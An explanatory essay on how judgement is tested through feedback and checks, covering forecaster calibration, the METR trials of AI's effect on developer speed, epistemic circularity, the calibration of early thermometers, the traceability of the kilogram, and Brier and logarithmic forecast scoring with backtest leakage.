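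Weather forecasters make similar predictions every day and learn by the next day whether they were right. Larrick and Feiler contrast this with emergency doctors, who see how patients do in the first few hours but often not later. The patients who come back aren't a fair sample of those they treated, and later treatment makes it hard to tell whether the first diagnosis was right. The two calibration studies alone can't prove that feedback explains the gap between forecasters and doctors, because predicting rain differs from diagnosing pneumonia in many other ways. But experienced bridge players, who also get quick, clear results, are almost perfectly calibrated too.

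Political experts do not get quick or clear feedback on their forecasts. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock spent about two decades collecting more than 80,000 forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. They assigned probabilities to possible outcomes, often that something would stay the same, increase or decrease. According to Kahneman and Klein's summary, the experts were no better than untrained newspaper readers at predicting political events in the long term. Larrick and Feiler say that pundits are only marginally better than novices.

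Kahneman and Klein conclude that long-term political forecasting is impossible because history depends on accidents, such as the sex of the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao. That conclusion goes further than the evidence, because long-range political forecasters also lack good feedback. Tetlock's experts therefore met neither condition for skill, and we can't tell from their results which failure explains their poor forecasts. Tetlock also found that experts who drew on many ideas forecast better than those devoted to one big theory. Some of that advantage could come from modesty, since people who rarely say 95% make fewer terrible mistakes even when events are random. But it's still a reason to look at shorter-range forecasts with regular scoring before deciding that political judgement is hopeless.

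### Programmers who misjudged their own speed

People can be wrong about their own work even when they finish a piece of it every few hours. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, a randomised trial at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The 16 experienced programmers in the trial had worked on their software projects for five years on average. They supplied 246 real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI tools. The researchers then randomly allowed or barred AI for each task. The programmers recorded their screens and reported how long each task took, two hours on average.

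The programmers' tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Before they started, they expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Economists who read a detailed description of the trial predicted a 39% cut, and machine-learning experts predicted 38%.

The programmers misjudged the overall effect even though the 19% figure came from their own time reports. Like the employer who never sees the rejected applicants at work, they lacked a comparison, because each did a task only once, with AI or without it, and never saw how long the other way would have taken. The random assignment made a comparison possible, but only for someone who added up the results. The lack of a comparison is a plausible but unproven explanation for their mistake. In *Does AI really make coding faster?*, Nate Rush,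 one of the researchers, told Davison that the study "does not fully speak to" why the gap exists.

METR (2025) considered "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" a much more robust lesson than "AI slows down developers". The programmers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are now very old, so the slowdown is weak evidence about current tools. It is also unclear how far the lesson about self-assessment extends, since it comes from 16 people doing one kind of work.

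METR tried to repeat the test with newer tools from August 2025, using 57 developers (10 of them from the first trial) and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) explained in February that selection had spoiled the comparison this time. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, so the keenest users tended to stay away. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks in case they had to do them without AI. One admitted to avoiding tasks that took two hours with AI but would take 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people choosier. Participants who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

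In the raw results, tasks took 18% less time with AI among the returning developers and 4% less among the new ones, but both confidence intervals included no effect (−38% to +9% and −15% to +9%). METR thinks the true speed-up is likely to be larger, partly because the missing people and tasks were probably the ones AI helped most, and partly because of what developers said in interviews. But its first trial showed that developers can badly misjudge how much AI speeds them up. The refusals are somewhat better evidence, because people gave up paid work to avoid working without AI. But someone might also refuse because AI makes the work more pleasant.

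In early 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast (METR, 2026). Of all the groups surveyed, METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in the value of their work. METR suspects that its staff had its earlier findings in mind, but acknowledges that they may have overcorrected or may do different work.

The other method doesn't ask anyone to work without AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot from November, gave participants eight hours to make the same program run faster and randomly assigned them either a newer model, Fable 5, or an older one, Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the others reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Since everyone worked on the same task, nobody could hold back tasks they disliked. But the pilot compared two models, so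 it doesn't measure how much faster people work with either one than without AI.

### Fields where results come late or never

A charity that hands out mosquito nets can count malaria cases the following year. A fund that tries to prevent a pandemic in 2070 has no such figure, because there may be no pandemic even if the fund was useless.

Effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible, supports both kinds of work. Some people in the movement say its funders have come to believe they can do enormous good without close contact with reality. The milder version of this criticism is that funders could get more feedback than they do and should make it a priority. The harsher version is that they quietly avoid feedback, by forgetting discouraging results and rewarding people who tell hopeful stories. They could do this without being dishonest,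 since someone who expects blame for a bad result has a reason not to measure it.

It doesn't help for defenders to answer that most charities are no better at this, because even if true, that doesn't make anyone's grants work. A better reply is that other things can substitute for direct feedback, and theory is the most impressive of them. Astronomers can predict an eclipse that will happen long after their deaths, and we should believe them because the same theory has correctly predicted many earlier eclipses.

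People can also learn from feedback that others received. Larrick and Feiler point out that medical students don't have to discover treatments by trial and error, because they start with what thousands of studies have found. Pilots can practise emergencies in a simulator without crashing a plane. The claim about learning is therefore too strong if it requires each person to get their own feedback from the world, but it becomes much more plausible once feedback gathered by a whole profession counts.

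Feedback doesn't help much if nobody in the profession has tested the theory behind the practice. Doctors had a theory that justified bleeding patients, and they kept doing it for centuries even though they saw sick people every day. A flight simulator is useful because engineers have compared it with real aircraft, but nobody can make that kind of comparison for a model of society in 2070.

The other substitute is a proxy, something measurable now that should indicate success later. Suppose the fund pays for air filters meant to slow a future pandemic. Engineers can test whether the filters remove virus-sized particles. A trial can test whether schools that install them have fewer sick days, and the fund can count how many schools still use them after five years. If the filters fail any of these checks, the fund learns decades before 2070 that its plan is in trouble. These checks don't test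 whether filters that reduce ordinary colds would also slow a new and more contagious disease.

Feedback on only part of a job can mislead as well as help. Kahneman and Klein argue that finance professionals, psychotherapists and intelligence analysts become overconfident partly because they get good feedback on their short-term judgements and then trust their long-term ones too. A pandemic-prevention fund could make the same mistake if it became very good at choosing projects that produce papers and win over officials, and took this as proof that it was good at preventing pandemics.

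A lot depends on whether anyone has checked the connection between the proxy and the result. Funders can partly check this with old projects, for example by taking programmes from the 1970s whose long-term effects are now known and asking whether the early signs distinguished those that worked from those that didn't. The sample would need to include forgotten programmes, because a list of famous successes would leave out the failures that looked just as promising at the start.

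## How can a check be trusted when it needs checking too?

We can check the forecaster against the rain gauge, but the gauge needs checking too. The weather office can pour in a measured jug of water and compare the reading with the amount poured, which is a good test if the jug is accurate. It can test the jug by weighing the water, if the scales are accurate. Anyone who trusts the scales because they remember them passing their last test is relying on their memory. Every check relies on an instrument, a memory or a standard that could be wrong, so someone who insisted on checking everything before trusting anything would never finish.

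### Using the senses to test the senses

In *Epistemic Circularity*, Alston (1986) applies this problem to perception. Suppose you believe there is a goldfinch outside the kitchen window. Someone else could look, but they would also rely on their eyes. A camera could record the scene, but somebody would have to look at the photograph. Even if ecologists could calculate where every goldfinch was, as astronomers calculated Neptune's position before anyone saw it, their theory would still be based on observations.

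Alston then imagines someone who lists many beliefs that came from the senses, finds that 97% of them were true, and concludes that the senses are reliable. The conclusion isn't one of the premises, but nobody could have marked those beliefs as true without trusting the senses. Alston calls it *epistemic circularity* when an argument that a source is reliable gets its premises from that source. He thinks memory, introspection and reasoning probably have the same problem.

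He also claims that such an argument can still justify its conclusion. Suppose seeing a tree is enough to justify believing that a tree is there, as long as nothing counts against it. Then you don't have to show that your eyes are reliable before you use them, and what you see can later support the claim that they are. If you first needed a justified belief that your eyes are reliable, then by the same reasoning that belief would need another behind it, and so on forever. If the demand has to stop somewhere, Alston sees no reason why it can't stop at the start. The argument can't persuade someone who really doubts their senses, though, because they would reject its premises.

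Titelbaum's *Tell Me You Love Me* retells a case, described by the philosopher Jonathan Vogel in 2000, that makes this look too easy. Roxanne has never tested her car's fuel gauge, although it works. One day it reads "full", so she believes the tank is full and notes that the gauge was right. The next day it reads "¼", so she believes the tank is a quarter full and notes that the gauge was right again. After ten days she has counted ten successes out of ten and concludes that the gauge is reliable.

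This is called *bootstrapping*, and it is obviously a bad way to test a gauge. Yet every step seems to be justified under Goldman's theory, reliabilism. The gauge is reliable, so her beliefs about the tank are justified. Her eyes are reliable, so her beliefs about the gauge's readings are justified too. The remaining steps involve only simple logic and counting.

Even if the needle had moved at random, Roxanne would have recorded ten successes out of ten. Nothing she did could have shown the gauge to be wrong, so she never checked it. She could check it at a petrol station. If her tank holds 40 litres and the gauge reads "¼", filling it should take about 30 litres. If it takes 38, either the gauge or the pump is wrong.

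Alston's argument about the senses looks uncomfortably similar to Roxanne's, and *Why Worry about Epistemic Circularity?* argues that accepting his view has worse consequences than he realised. One important difference is that a survey of the senses can give an unfavourable result, provided that it compares observations with one another and doesn't count each as proof of itself. For example, a stick in water looks bent but feels straight, and a second look often corrects the first. The survey still couldn't reveal an error that affected every sense in the same way.

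### The first thermometers

Early thermometer makers had the same problem as Roxanne, but no petrol pump. The philosopher Hasok Chang tells their story in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). A maker could mark 0 where the liquid stood in melting ice and 100 where it stood in boiling water, then divide the space between them evenly. But different liquids then gave different readings. In an example from NYU's lecture notes on the book, also titled *Inventing Temperature*, an alcohol thermometer read 44 and a water one read 26 when a mercury one read 50.

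At most one of them could be right. Mercury would be the correct choice if it expanded by the same amount with every degree. To find out, someone would have to compare its volume with the true temperature at many points, which would require a thermometer they already knew to be accurate.

Even the fixed points were unreliable. *How scientists made temperature measurable* (Granados Mateo, 2026) describes how the best thermometers of the 1770s gave boiling points for water that differed by several degrees Fahrenheit. The Genevan natural philosopher Jean-André De Luc spent four weeks shaking a flask of water almost constantly to remove the air. At normal pressure, this water reached 112.2°C before boiling explosively. Steam at standard pressure proved a steadier reference than the boiling water itself.

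De Luc also tried to find the true temperature by mixing equal amounts of ice-cold and boiling water, which should end up halfway between the two. On his scale, where water boiled at 80, that meant 40. The mercury thermometer read 38.6, the alcohol one 33.7 and the water one only 19.2, so mercury seemed clearly the most accurate. But De Luc had assumed that water needs the same amount of heat to warm by one degree whatever its temperature. The chemist John Dalton rejected this assumption, and nobody could settle the matter without a trustworthy thermometer.

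In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault asked an easier question, whether thermometers of the same type agreed with each other. If they gave different readings in the same conditions, they couldn't all be right. Mercury thermometers failed this test at high temperatures because the type of glass affected the reading. According to the NYU notes, when an air thermometer read 350°C, a mercury thermometer made of ordinary glass read 354°C and one made of crystal read 360.5°C. Air thermometers filled at different densities stayed within about 0.3°C of each other up to about 340°C.

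The test required no theory of heat, though it did assume that a thing has only one temperature at a time, which is hard to deny if temperature is a real property. A type of thermometer can pass the test and still be wrong, since all air thermometers might share an error. Regnault also tried a thermometer filled with a different gas, and its reading differed from the air thermometer's by almost 3°C at about 320°C. As Granados Mateo says, there was no final proof, and scientists had to judge when the agreement was good enough to build on.

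Regnault even used a mercury thermometer inside his air thermometer, to correct for the air in some thin tubes. But the tubes held so little air that an error in the correction would hardly have changed the result.

Chang calls this sort of progress *epistemic iteration*. People start with beliefs and instruments that may be faulty, and use them to find and correct the faults in those same beliefs and instruments. People trusted the first instruments for comparing warmth because they roughly matched what people felt, but later used them to show that those feelings had been wrong. Chang compares this to looking in a mirror through scratched glasses and still being able to see the scratches on them.

 

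A problem Fahrenheit faced shows how repetition can remove an error. He wanted to measure the temperature of a mixture of two liquids, but the container warmed or cooled it. To avoid this, the container should start at the temperature of the mixture, but that temperature is not yet known. The NYU notes give Chang's solution, which is to start the container halfway between the temperatures of the two liquids, measure the mixture, set the container to the measured temperature and repeat. Suppose the right answer is 60°, the container starts at 50°, and warming the container takes a tenth as much heat as warming the liquids. The first reading will be 59.1°, the second 59.9° and the third 59.99°.

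The readings approach 60° even though nobody knew the answer in advance. But if the thermometer always reads two degrees too high, they will approach 62°, and more repetition won't help. Finding that error requires another thermometer, preferably one that works differently. The French physicist Claude Pouillet measured the freezing point of mercury this way, using an air thermometer, alcohol thermometers and an electrical device. None was beyond doubt, but they all gave about −40°C.

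### From a shop scale to the kilogram

A greengrocer can't repeat two centuries of experiments before weighing apples. What the greengrocer can have is *traceability*. In JCGM's *metrological traceability*, an entry in the official international vocabulary of measurement, a result is traceable if a "documented unbroken chain of calibrations" connects it to a reference, with every calibration adding something to the uncertainty. Calibrating an instrument means comparing it with a standard, so that people know how to turn its readings into measurements and how uncertain those measurements are. (This is different from the calibration of forecasts.)

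The chain for a shop scale might start with an inspector putting a one-kilogram test weight on the scale. A regional laboratory has compared that weight with a more accurate one, and a national laboratory has compared the more accurate weight with its own standard. That standard has a documented link to the international value of the kilogram.

Each comparison adds some uncertainty. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the total is the square root of the sum of the squares. In this example, the first figure is the real one for 2026 and the others are invented:

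| Link in the chain | Uncertainty it adds | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| International value of the kilogram | 0.02 mg | 0.02 mg |
| National standard | 0.03 mg | 0.04 mg |
| Regional laboratory's weight | 0.5 mg | 0.5 mg |
| Inspector's weight | 5 mg | 5 mg |
| Shop scale | 1,000 mg | 1,000 mg |

The total uncertainty never falls from one link to the next, but almost all of it comes from the worst link, so a more accurate reference kilogram would make almost no difference to the greengrocer's scale. The total also depends on whether the links' errors are independent. Four links of 3 mg each add up to 6 mg if they are, but 12 mg if the errors always go in the same direction.

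A traceable result can still be wrong or useless. If the greengrocer leaves a basket on the scale, the chain of calibrations remains unbroken, but the customer pays for the weight of the basket. *Metrological Traceability* (Possolo, Bruce and Watters), a guide from the US national measurement institute, also stresses that traceability puts no limit on the size of the uncertainty. An uncertainty of one gram is fine for weighing apples but not for measuring out a few milligrams of a drug.

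Until 2019, the chain ended at a metal cylinder kept near Paris, which weighed one kilogram by definition. No comparison could show that the cylinder was wrong, because if it had lost a speck of metal, it would still have weighed one kilogram and the official weight of everything else would have increased.

The definition of the kilogram now fixes the value of the Planck constant, and laboratories have to turn that value into actual masses. The International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM, 2025) lists ten institutes that compared their results between September 2024 and December 2025. Six used Kibble balances, which weigh an object against an electromagnetic force, and one used a related device called a joule balance. The other three used spheres of very pure silicon and worked out each sphere's mass from its size and the spacing of its atoms.

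The institutes' results don't yet agree closely enough for each to rely on its own, so they share a "consensus value", the average from the three latest comparisons. BIPM's *Calculation of the Consensus Value for the Kilogram 2026* (2026) puts the old cylinder 12 micrograms below a kilogram, with a standard uncertainty of 20 micrograms, so the cylinder may not be light, but it's now possible to ask whether it is. At the top of the chain, in place of a perfect standard, a group of laboratories checks whether its results agree, much as Regnault did with his thermometers.

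### When does agreement count as evidence?

The seven electrical balances might all be wrong because of the same mistake about electricity. That mistake probably wouldn't shift the results from the silicon spheres by the same amount, so agreement between the balances and the spheres is better evidence than agreement among the balances.

The most famous argument of this kind comes from the French physicist Jean Perrin, at a time when some leading scientists still doubted that atoms existed. Perrin wanted to find Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a standard amount of a substance, such as about 18 grams of water. In one experiment, he counted tiny grains of resin floating in water at different heights. The grains thin out towards the top, as air does on a mountain, because gravity pulls them down while collisions with water molecules keep scattering them. If *n*(0) is the concentration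 at the bottom, the concentration at height *h* is

*n*(*h*) = *n*(0) × e^(−*wNh*/*RT*)

where *w* is the weight of a grain in water, *R* is the gas constant, *T* is the temperature and *N* is Avogadro's number. Perrin could measure everything except *N*, so he could calculate it.

Other methods had little to do with resin. One used the blue of the sky, which depends on how strongly air molecules scatter sunlight. Another used radioactivity, by comparing the number of particles that radium gives off with the volume of helium they become. In *Les Atomes* (1913), Perrin listed thirteen values, all between 6.0 × 10²³ and 7.5 × 10²³. The modern value is 6.02 × 10²³.

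If molecules didn't exist, it would be very strange for the colour of the sky and the helium from radium to give nearly the same count of them. Suppose a faulty method is equally likely to give a result in any of ten ranges. Five unrelated faulty methods would then all give results in the same range only once in 10,000 times. Perrin's thirteen methods weren't all unrelated, since several used the same theory of how grains move in a liquid. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among thirteen unrelated methods would be, but it is still strong evidence.

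The same reasoning applies to people who look for mistakes. Suppose a text contains 1,000 errors and two proofreaders each miss 10% of them. The first misses 100. If the second's misses are independent of the first's, the second catches 90 of those, and only 10 errors get past both. If they both miss the same errors, the second catches none of the 100.

Most real cases fall somewhere in between. Perhaps 5% of the errors are impossible for any proofreader to see, such as a wrong date that looks perfectly normal, and each proofreader misses about one in nineteen of the rest. Each still misses 10% overall, but extra proofreaders now help much less:

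| Proofreaders | Missed by all, if misses are independent | Missed by all, if 5% of errors are invisible | Missed by all, if misses are identical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.0% | 10% |

It can be hard to tell which column applies. An editor can estimate how many errors the text contains by multiplying the two proofreaders' counts and dividing by the number of errors that both found. If each finds 900, and 810 of these are the same, the estimate is 900 × 900 ÷ 810 = 1,000, which is correct. But if both find the same 900, their perfect agreement makes the estimate 900, and the editor concludes that no errors are left when there are actually 100.

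The editor could plant some errors and count how many get past both proofreaders. This is a good test, but only for the kinds of error the editor thought to plant. Choosing checkers who work differently helps more, for example someone who reads for sense and someone who looks up every date. Two AI checkers built on the same model may be closer to one proofreader reading twice. Even independent methods can agree while measuring something other than what people want to know, which is a question of *construct validity*.

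### What coherentists and sceptics would say

*Coherentists* think that beliefs are justified by how well they support each other, and that knowledge doesn't need a starting point that is beyond doubt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* describes Chang and the philosopher Bas van Fraassen as taking this approach to measurement. In the history of the thermometer, people improved their idea of temperature and their ways of measuring it together, and each improvement in one helped with the other. On this view, that history looks viciously circular only to someone who demands a starting point free of assumptions.

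Coherence is much better evidence when the parts could easily have failed to fit. A novelist can make a novel coherent by deciding what happens in it, but Regnault couldn't make his mercury thermometers agree. This answers the usual objection that a good novel is coherent too, though it goes beyond pure coherentism by giving a special role to observations that nobody controls.

Sceptics won't accept agreement between measurements as proof, because they can ask how Regnault knew what his thermometers read. If Descartes's demon produces every observation, then our observations of the air thermometer, the silicon spheres and the blue sky all have the same source, and their agreement proves nothing. No further measurement can answer this objection. Coherentism can't answer it either. Alston points out that people who defend the rule that coherent beliefs are probably true by showing that it coheres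 with their other beliefs are already relying on the rule.

Alston accepts that nobody can prove all their beliefs at once. We can support any particular belief as firmly as we like, he says, but that support relies on other beliefs, which need support in turn. He denies that this makes our beliefs unjustified. That would follow only if we had to justify every assumption before relying on it, and he sees no good reason to accept that requirement. This seems right, but it shows only that our beliefs may be justified, so a determined sceptic can still ask whether they are.

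But the sceptic's doubt applies equally to everything, so it gives no reason to trust the television commentator as much as the weather forecaster. The suspicion that a particular gauge has jammed, by contrast, is a reason to trust that gauge less than others, and pouring in some water can settle it. The claim about trust can require checks that the judgement could have failed, and that are unlikely to go wrong in the same way as the judgement. It can't require a record in which every check has itself been checked, since no such record exists.

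People can also stop checking when the remaining errors are too small to matter. If the weather office's jug is 1% too big, the office will slightly misjudge how much rain its gauge collects, but it will still know whether it rained.

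## How does forecasting turn outcomes into a test of judgement?

One day's weather can't show whether a 70% chance of rain was a good forecast, so people test forecasters over many questions. For each one, they write the question, collect a probability, wait for the outcome and calculate a score.

The television commentator's warning that a trade dispute could tip the region into recession is too vague to test. A better question would be whether the statistics office's first estimates will show the region's output falling for two quarters in a row by the end of 2027. This question has a date and a *resolution rule*, which fixes in advance what evidence will settle the answer. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) describes a continuing test of AI forecasters that uses software to produce such questions. In one template, the question is whether the number of protests in Niger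 will be at least 10% above this month's figure by a certain date, and the answer comes from a public database of conflicts.

### The Brier and logarithmic scores

The most common score is the *Brier score*, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the square of the gap between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o*, where *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

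Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

A forecaster who gives rain a 70% chance scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25 every time.

The *logarithmic score* is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. The two scores differ most when a forecaster is confident and wrong:

| Probability given to what happened | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
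|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 4.61 |
| 0% | 1 | infinite |

If a forecaster calls something impossible and it then happens, the logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty that no later forecasts can offset. The Brier score penalizes the same mistake only slightly more than a forecast of 1%.

Both are *proper scoring rules*, which means that forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe. For the Brier score, suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of rain is *q* but states *p*. With probability *q* it will rain and the score will be (1 − *p*)². Otherwise the score will be *p*². The expected score is therefore

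*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*²

Multiplying this out gives *q* − 2*qp* + *p*², which is the same as

(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The second part doesn't depend on what the forecaster states. The first part is a square, so its minimum is zero, reached only when *p* = *q*. A forecaster who believes the probability is 70% can expect a score of 0.21 from stating 70%, 0.25 from stating 90% and 0.30 from stating 100%. For the logarithmic score, the expected value is −*q* ln *p* − (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*), and setting its slope to zero also gives *p* = *q*.

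If the score were the distance between the forecast and the outcome, without squaring, the same forecaster would expect 0.42 from an honest 70% and only 0.30 from a dishonest 100%, so exaggerating would improve their expected score.

A proper score encourages honesty only in someone who wants a good score on average. When a thousand entrants compete for a single prize, a careful forecaster will rarely come first, so exaggerating and hoping for luck can make sense. The Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest, reduces this temptation. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, its human participants shared the prize money in proportion to their points.

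### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose Ana and Ben both forecast the same 100 events, and 30 of them happen. Ana says 30% every time. Ben says 60% for 40 of the events, of which 24 happen, and 10% for the other 60, of which 6 happen. Both are perfectly calibrated, since events happen exactly as often as they say. But only Ben can tell the likelier events from the less likely ones, so his average Brier score is 0.15 and Ana's is 0.21 (lower is better).

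In 1973 Allan Murphy, the meteorologist who also studied the calibration of rain forecasts, showed how to split the average score into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + base-rate uncertainty

To calculate them, we group the forecasts by stated probability. *Calibration error* is the squared gap between each group's stated probability and the share of its events that happened, averaged over all the forecasts. *Discrimination* (Murphy called it "resolution") is the squared gap between each group's share and the overall share of events that happened, averaged in the same way. For Ben this is 0.4 × (0.6 − 0.3)² + 0.6 × (0.1 − 0.3)² = 0.06. *Base-rate uncertainty* depends only on the events. It is *b*(1 − *b*), where *b* is the overall share, so here it is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21.

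Now add Cara, who sorts the events exactly as Ben does but says 100% where he says 60% and 0% where he says 10%:

| Forecaster | Calibration error | Discrimination | Base-rate uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Ben | 0 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Cara | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.22 |

Cara picks the right side 78 times out of 100 but scores worse than Ana, who knows nothing about individual cases. Cara is still more useful than Ana, because her forecasts can be improved by a simple correction and Ana's can't. Anyone who has seen Cara's record can read her "100%" as 60% and her "0%" as 10%, and will do as well as Ben if her habits don't change.

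Real forecasts don't fall into such neat groups, and the choice of groups affects the result. *Using prediction polling to harness collective intelligence for disease forecasting* reports a crowd's calibration error as 0.0043 with forecasts grouped to the nearest 1%, but 0.0015 with groups 5% wide. Merging groups tends to lower the figure because errors in opposite directions cancel out, so calibration figures from two studies are hard to compare unless both use the same grouping.

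### Better than what?

Ben's 0.15 means little until we know how hard the questions were. If only 1% of the events in some other set happen, a forecaster who says 1% every time will score 0.0099 without any insight at all. The usual solution is to compare the forecaster with a reference forecast on the same questions:

skill = 1 − (forecaster's score ÷ reference's score)

Ben's skill is 1 − 0.15/0.21, or 29%, measured against Ana, and 40% measured against someone who always says 50%. But by that easier standard Ana has 16% skill too, even though she knows only the base rate.

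The price in a *prediction market* is a much harder reference to beat. People in these markets trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 30 cents implies a probability of roughly 30%. Someone who thinks the real chance is 50% expects to gain 20 cents on each contract, and their buying pushes the price up. If the market scored 0.14 on Ben's questions, his skill compared with it would be −7%.

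A good score might also come from copying the market. Vaticinus Research's *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026) points out that forecasters who repeat the price score almost as well as those who reach the same number by their own reasoning. Subtracting the market's score from everyone else's doesn't separate them, because it changes every score by the same amount. A better test is whether combining a forecaster's predictions with the price produces better forecasts than the price alone. Someone who scores worse than the market can pass this test if they know something that traders don't.

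The comparison also has to cover the same questions, since forecasters who are allowed to skip questions can choose easy ones, like Sosa's archer who shoots only at targets a foot away. ForecastBench requires an answer to every question. If a model skips a question based on a database, the organisers enter a forecast of 50%.

### A million forecasts

In October 2026 the journal PNAS published a study by the psychologist Michael Gilead of Tel Aviv University and colleagues, who tested 1,014,122 forecasts. According to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026), a news report in Russian, the forecasts came from Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus. The first three are prediction markets, and Metaculus collects forecasts without trading. The data covered ten years and 12 domains, from elections to technology, and the forecasts were made from a few hours to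 several years ahead.

Overall, events happened about as often as the forecasts implied. According to the abstract, quoted in full in Tabarrok (2026), *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*, this pattern was evident across the platforms and "many domains", but there were systematic errors in some highly consequential areas. NEWSru.co.il reports that the platforms overestimated the chances of events related to military conflict, international relations and technology, and underestimated the chances of events related to elections.

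Globes' *החוקר שבדק מיליון הימורים ומוכן להמר בעצמו על תוצאות הבחירות*, a Hebrew interview with Gilead, reports that security events priced at 75% happened only about 63% of the time. Forecasts of war were more accurate than forecasts of peace, which Gilead attributes to people wanting peace, even when they have money at stake.

An overall average can easily hide an error like this, because 80% of the questions were about sport and economics. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) counts 43.2 million trades on sport on Kalshi alone. Suppose security questions made up 5% of the forecasts at 75%, and all the others were perfectly calibrated. The events forecast at 75% would still happen 74.4% of the time, which would look excellent on a graph. But someone deciding whether to evacuate an embassy needs the figure for security questions.

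Forecasts can be beaten even when their stated probabilities match how often events happen, although Tabarrok says of such forecasts, "Can't beat that." Ana's forecasts also match perfectly, and Ben's are much better. Calibration alone therefore can't show how much of the future people can foresee. *The knowability of the future*, which appears to be an earlier version of the study, suggested that the future may be "statistically knowable" earlier and more broadly than people often assume. The published abstract makes the more modest claim that the forecasts contain meaningful information about uncertainty in the real world.

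NEWSru.co.il reports that the forecasts were already well calibrated a quarter of the way through a contract's life. After that, they became more accurate mostly because participants got better at discrimination, which means telling apart the events that would happen and those that wouldn't. The team also compared the markets' Brier scores with several references, including a coin toss, which even Ana beats.

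### Which questions get an answer?

Some predictions are too vague to score. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that looked into old long-range forecasts, gives the example of a 1964 prediction that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988. Whether this came true depends on how accurate a forecast must be to count as reliable.

Careful wording doesn't remove the problem completely. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, says that Metaculus annuls roughly 8% of its questions because of ambiguity or other issues. Leaving these out may make forecasters look better than they are, since a question can become ambiguous because something happened that nobody had thought of. ForecastBench also marks its database questions against the latest available figures, so a revision to official statistics can turn a right answer into a wrong one.

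Most records are also dominated by questions that settle quickly, which can bias the results. Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance to each of 100 events happening within five years, and 40 of them do, spread evenly over that time. After two years, 16 have happened, and the other 84 are still open because they have three years left. Someone who scored only the settled questions would find that all 16 events had happened and conclude that the forecaster's probabilities were much too low. Waiting until all 100 deadlines have passed solves this, but it takes five years.

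ForecastBench provisionally scores forecasts on unsettled market questions by comparing them with the crowd's forecast from the day before. Karger and colleagues defend this by arguing that crowds tend to get closer to the truth as the deadline approaches. But until a question is settled, forecasters who rightly disagree with the crowd will look worse than those who copy it.

Other useful questions rarely appear in forecasting records. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* notes that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on traditional questions, but that policymakers often want to know what would happen *if* they did something. A forecast of what will happen to crime if a city hires more police can be scored only if the city hires them. Even then, a good score wouldn't show that the police affected crime, since the city might have hired them because crime was starting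 to rise.

### Testing forecasters on the past

Waiting for outcomes is slow, so developers often use *backtests*, in which a forecaster answers questions about past events as if they hadn't happened yet. Backtests work badly on people, who can't forget who won an election. Hindustan Times explains that AI companies can give a model a snapshot of old data, change its instructions and run it again on the same questions.

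Later information can leak into a forecasting test. Karger and colleagues give the example of asking a model whether a nuclear weapon will be detonated in 2023. The test is fair only if the model has no information from after the end of that year, and preferably none from after the supposed forecast date. But developers usually estimate a model's cut-off date from its main training text, and the estimate may be wrong. Further training may also add later facts. If the model can search the web, it may find an old article with a correction added the following month.

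Test questions can leak information about the outcomes. Someone who writes questions from an old newspaper will tend to ask about things that became news. For example, they are more likely to ask "Will the finance minister resign by March?" if the minister did resign.

A small leak can make a forecaster look much more skilled than it is. If its true score is 0.15 but 20 of its 100 answers come from hindsight and are perfect, the score falls to about 0.12, and its apparent skill compared with Ana's forecasts rises from 29% to 43%.

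To prevent this, ForecastBench uses only questions whose answers nobody knows when the forecasts are due. Developers get 1,000 questions 24 hours before the deadline, which makes it impractical for people to answer them by hand and pass the work off as a model's.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

Unlike a rain forecast, a forecast about people can affect the outcome by changing what they do. Karger and colleagues mention that forecasts of the Covid-19 pandemic in early 2020 prompted local lockdowns. If a forecast of 10,000 deaths leads to a lockdown and 2,000 people die, the forecaster looks wrong, even if 10,000 would have died without the lockdown. A forecast that a bank will fail can instead cause the failure, because customers who believe it withdraw their money.

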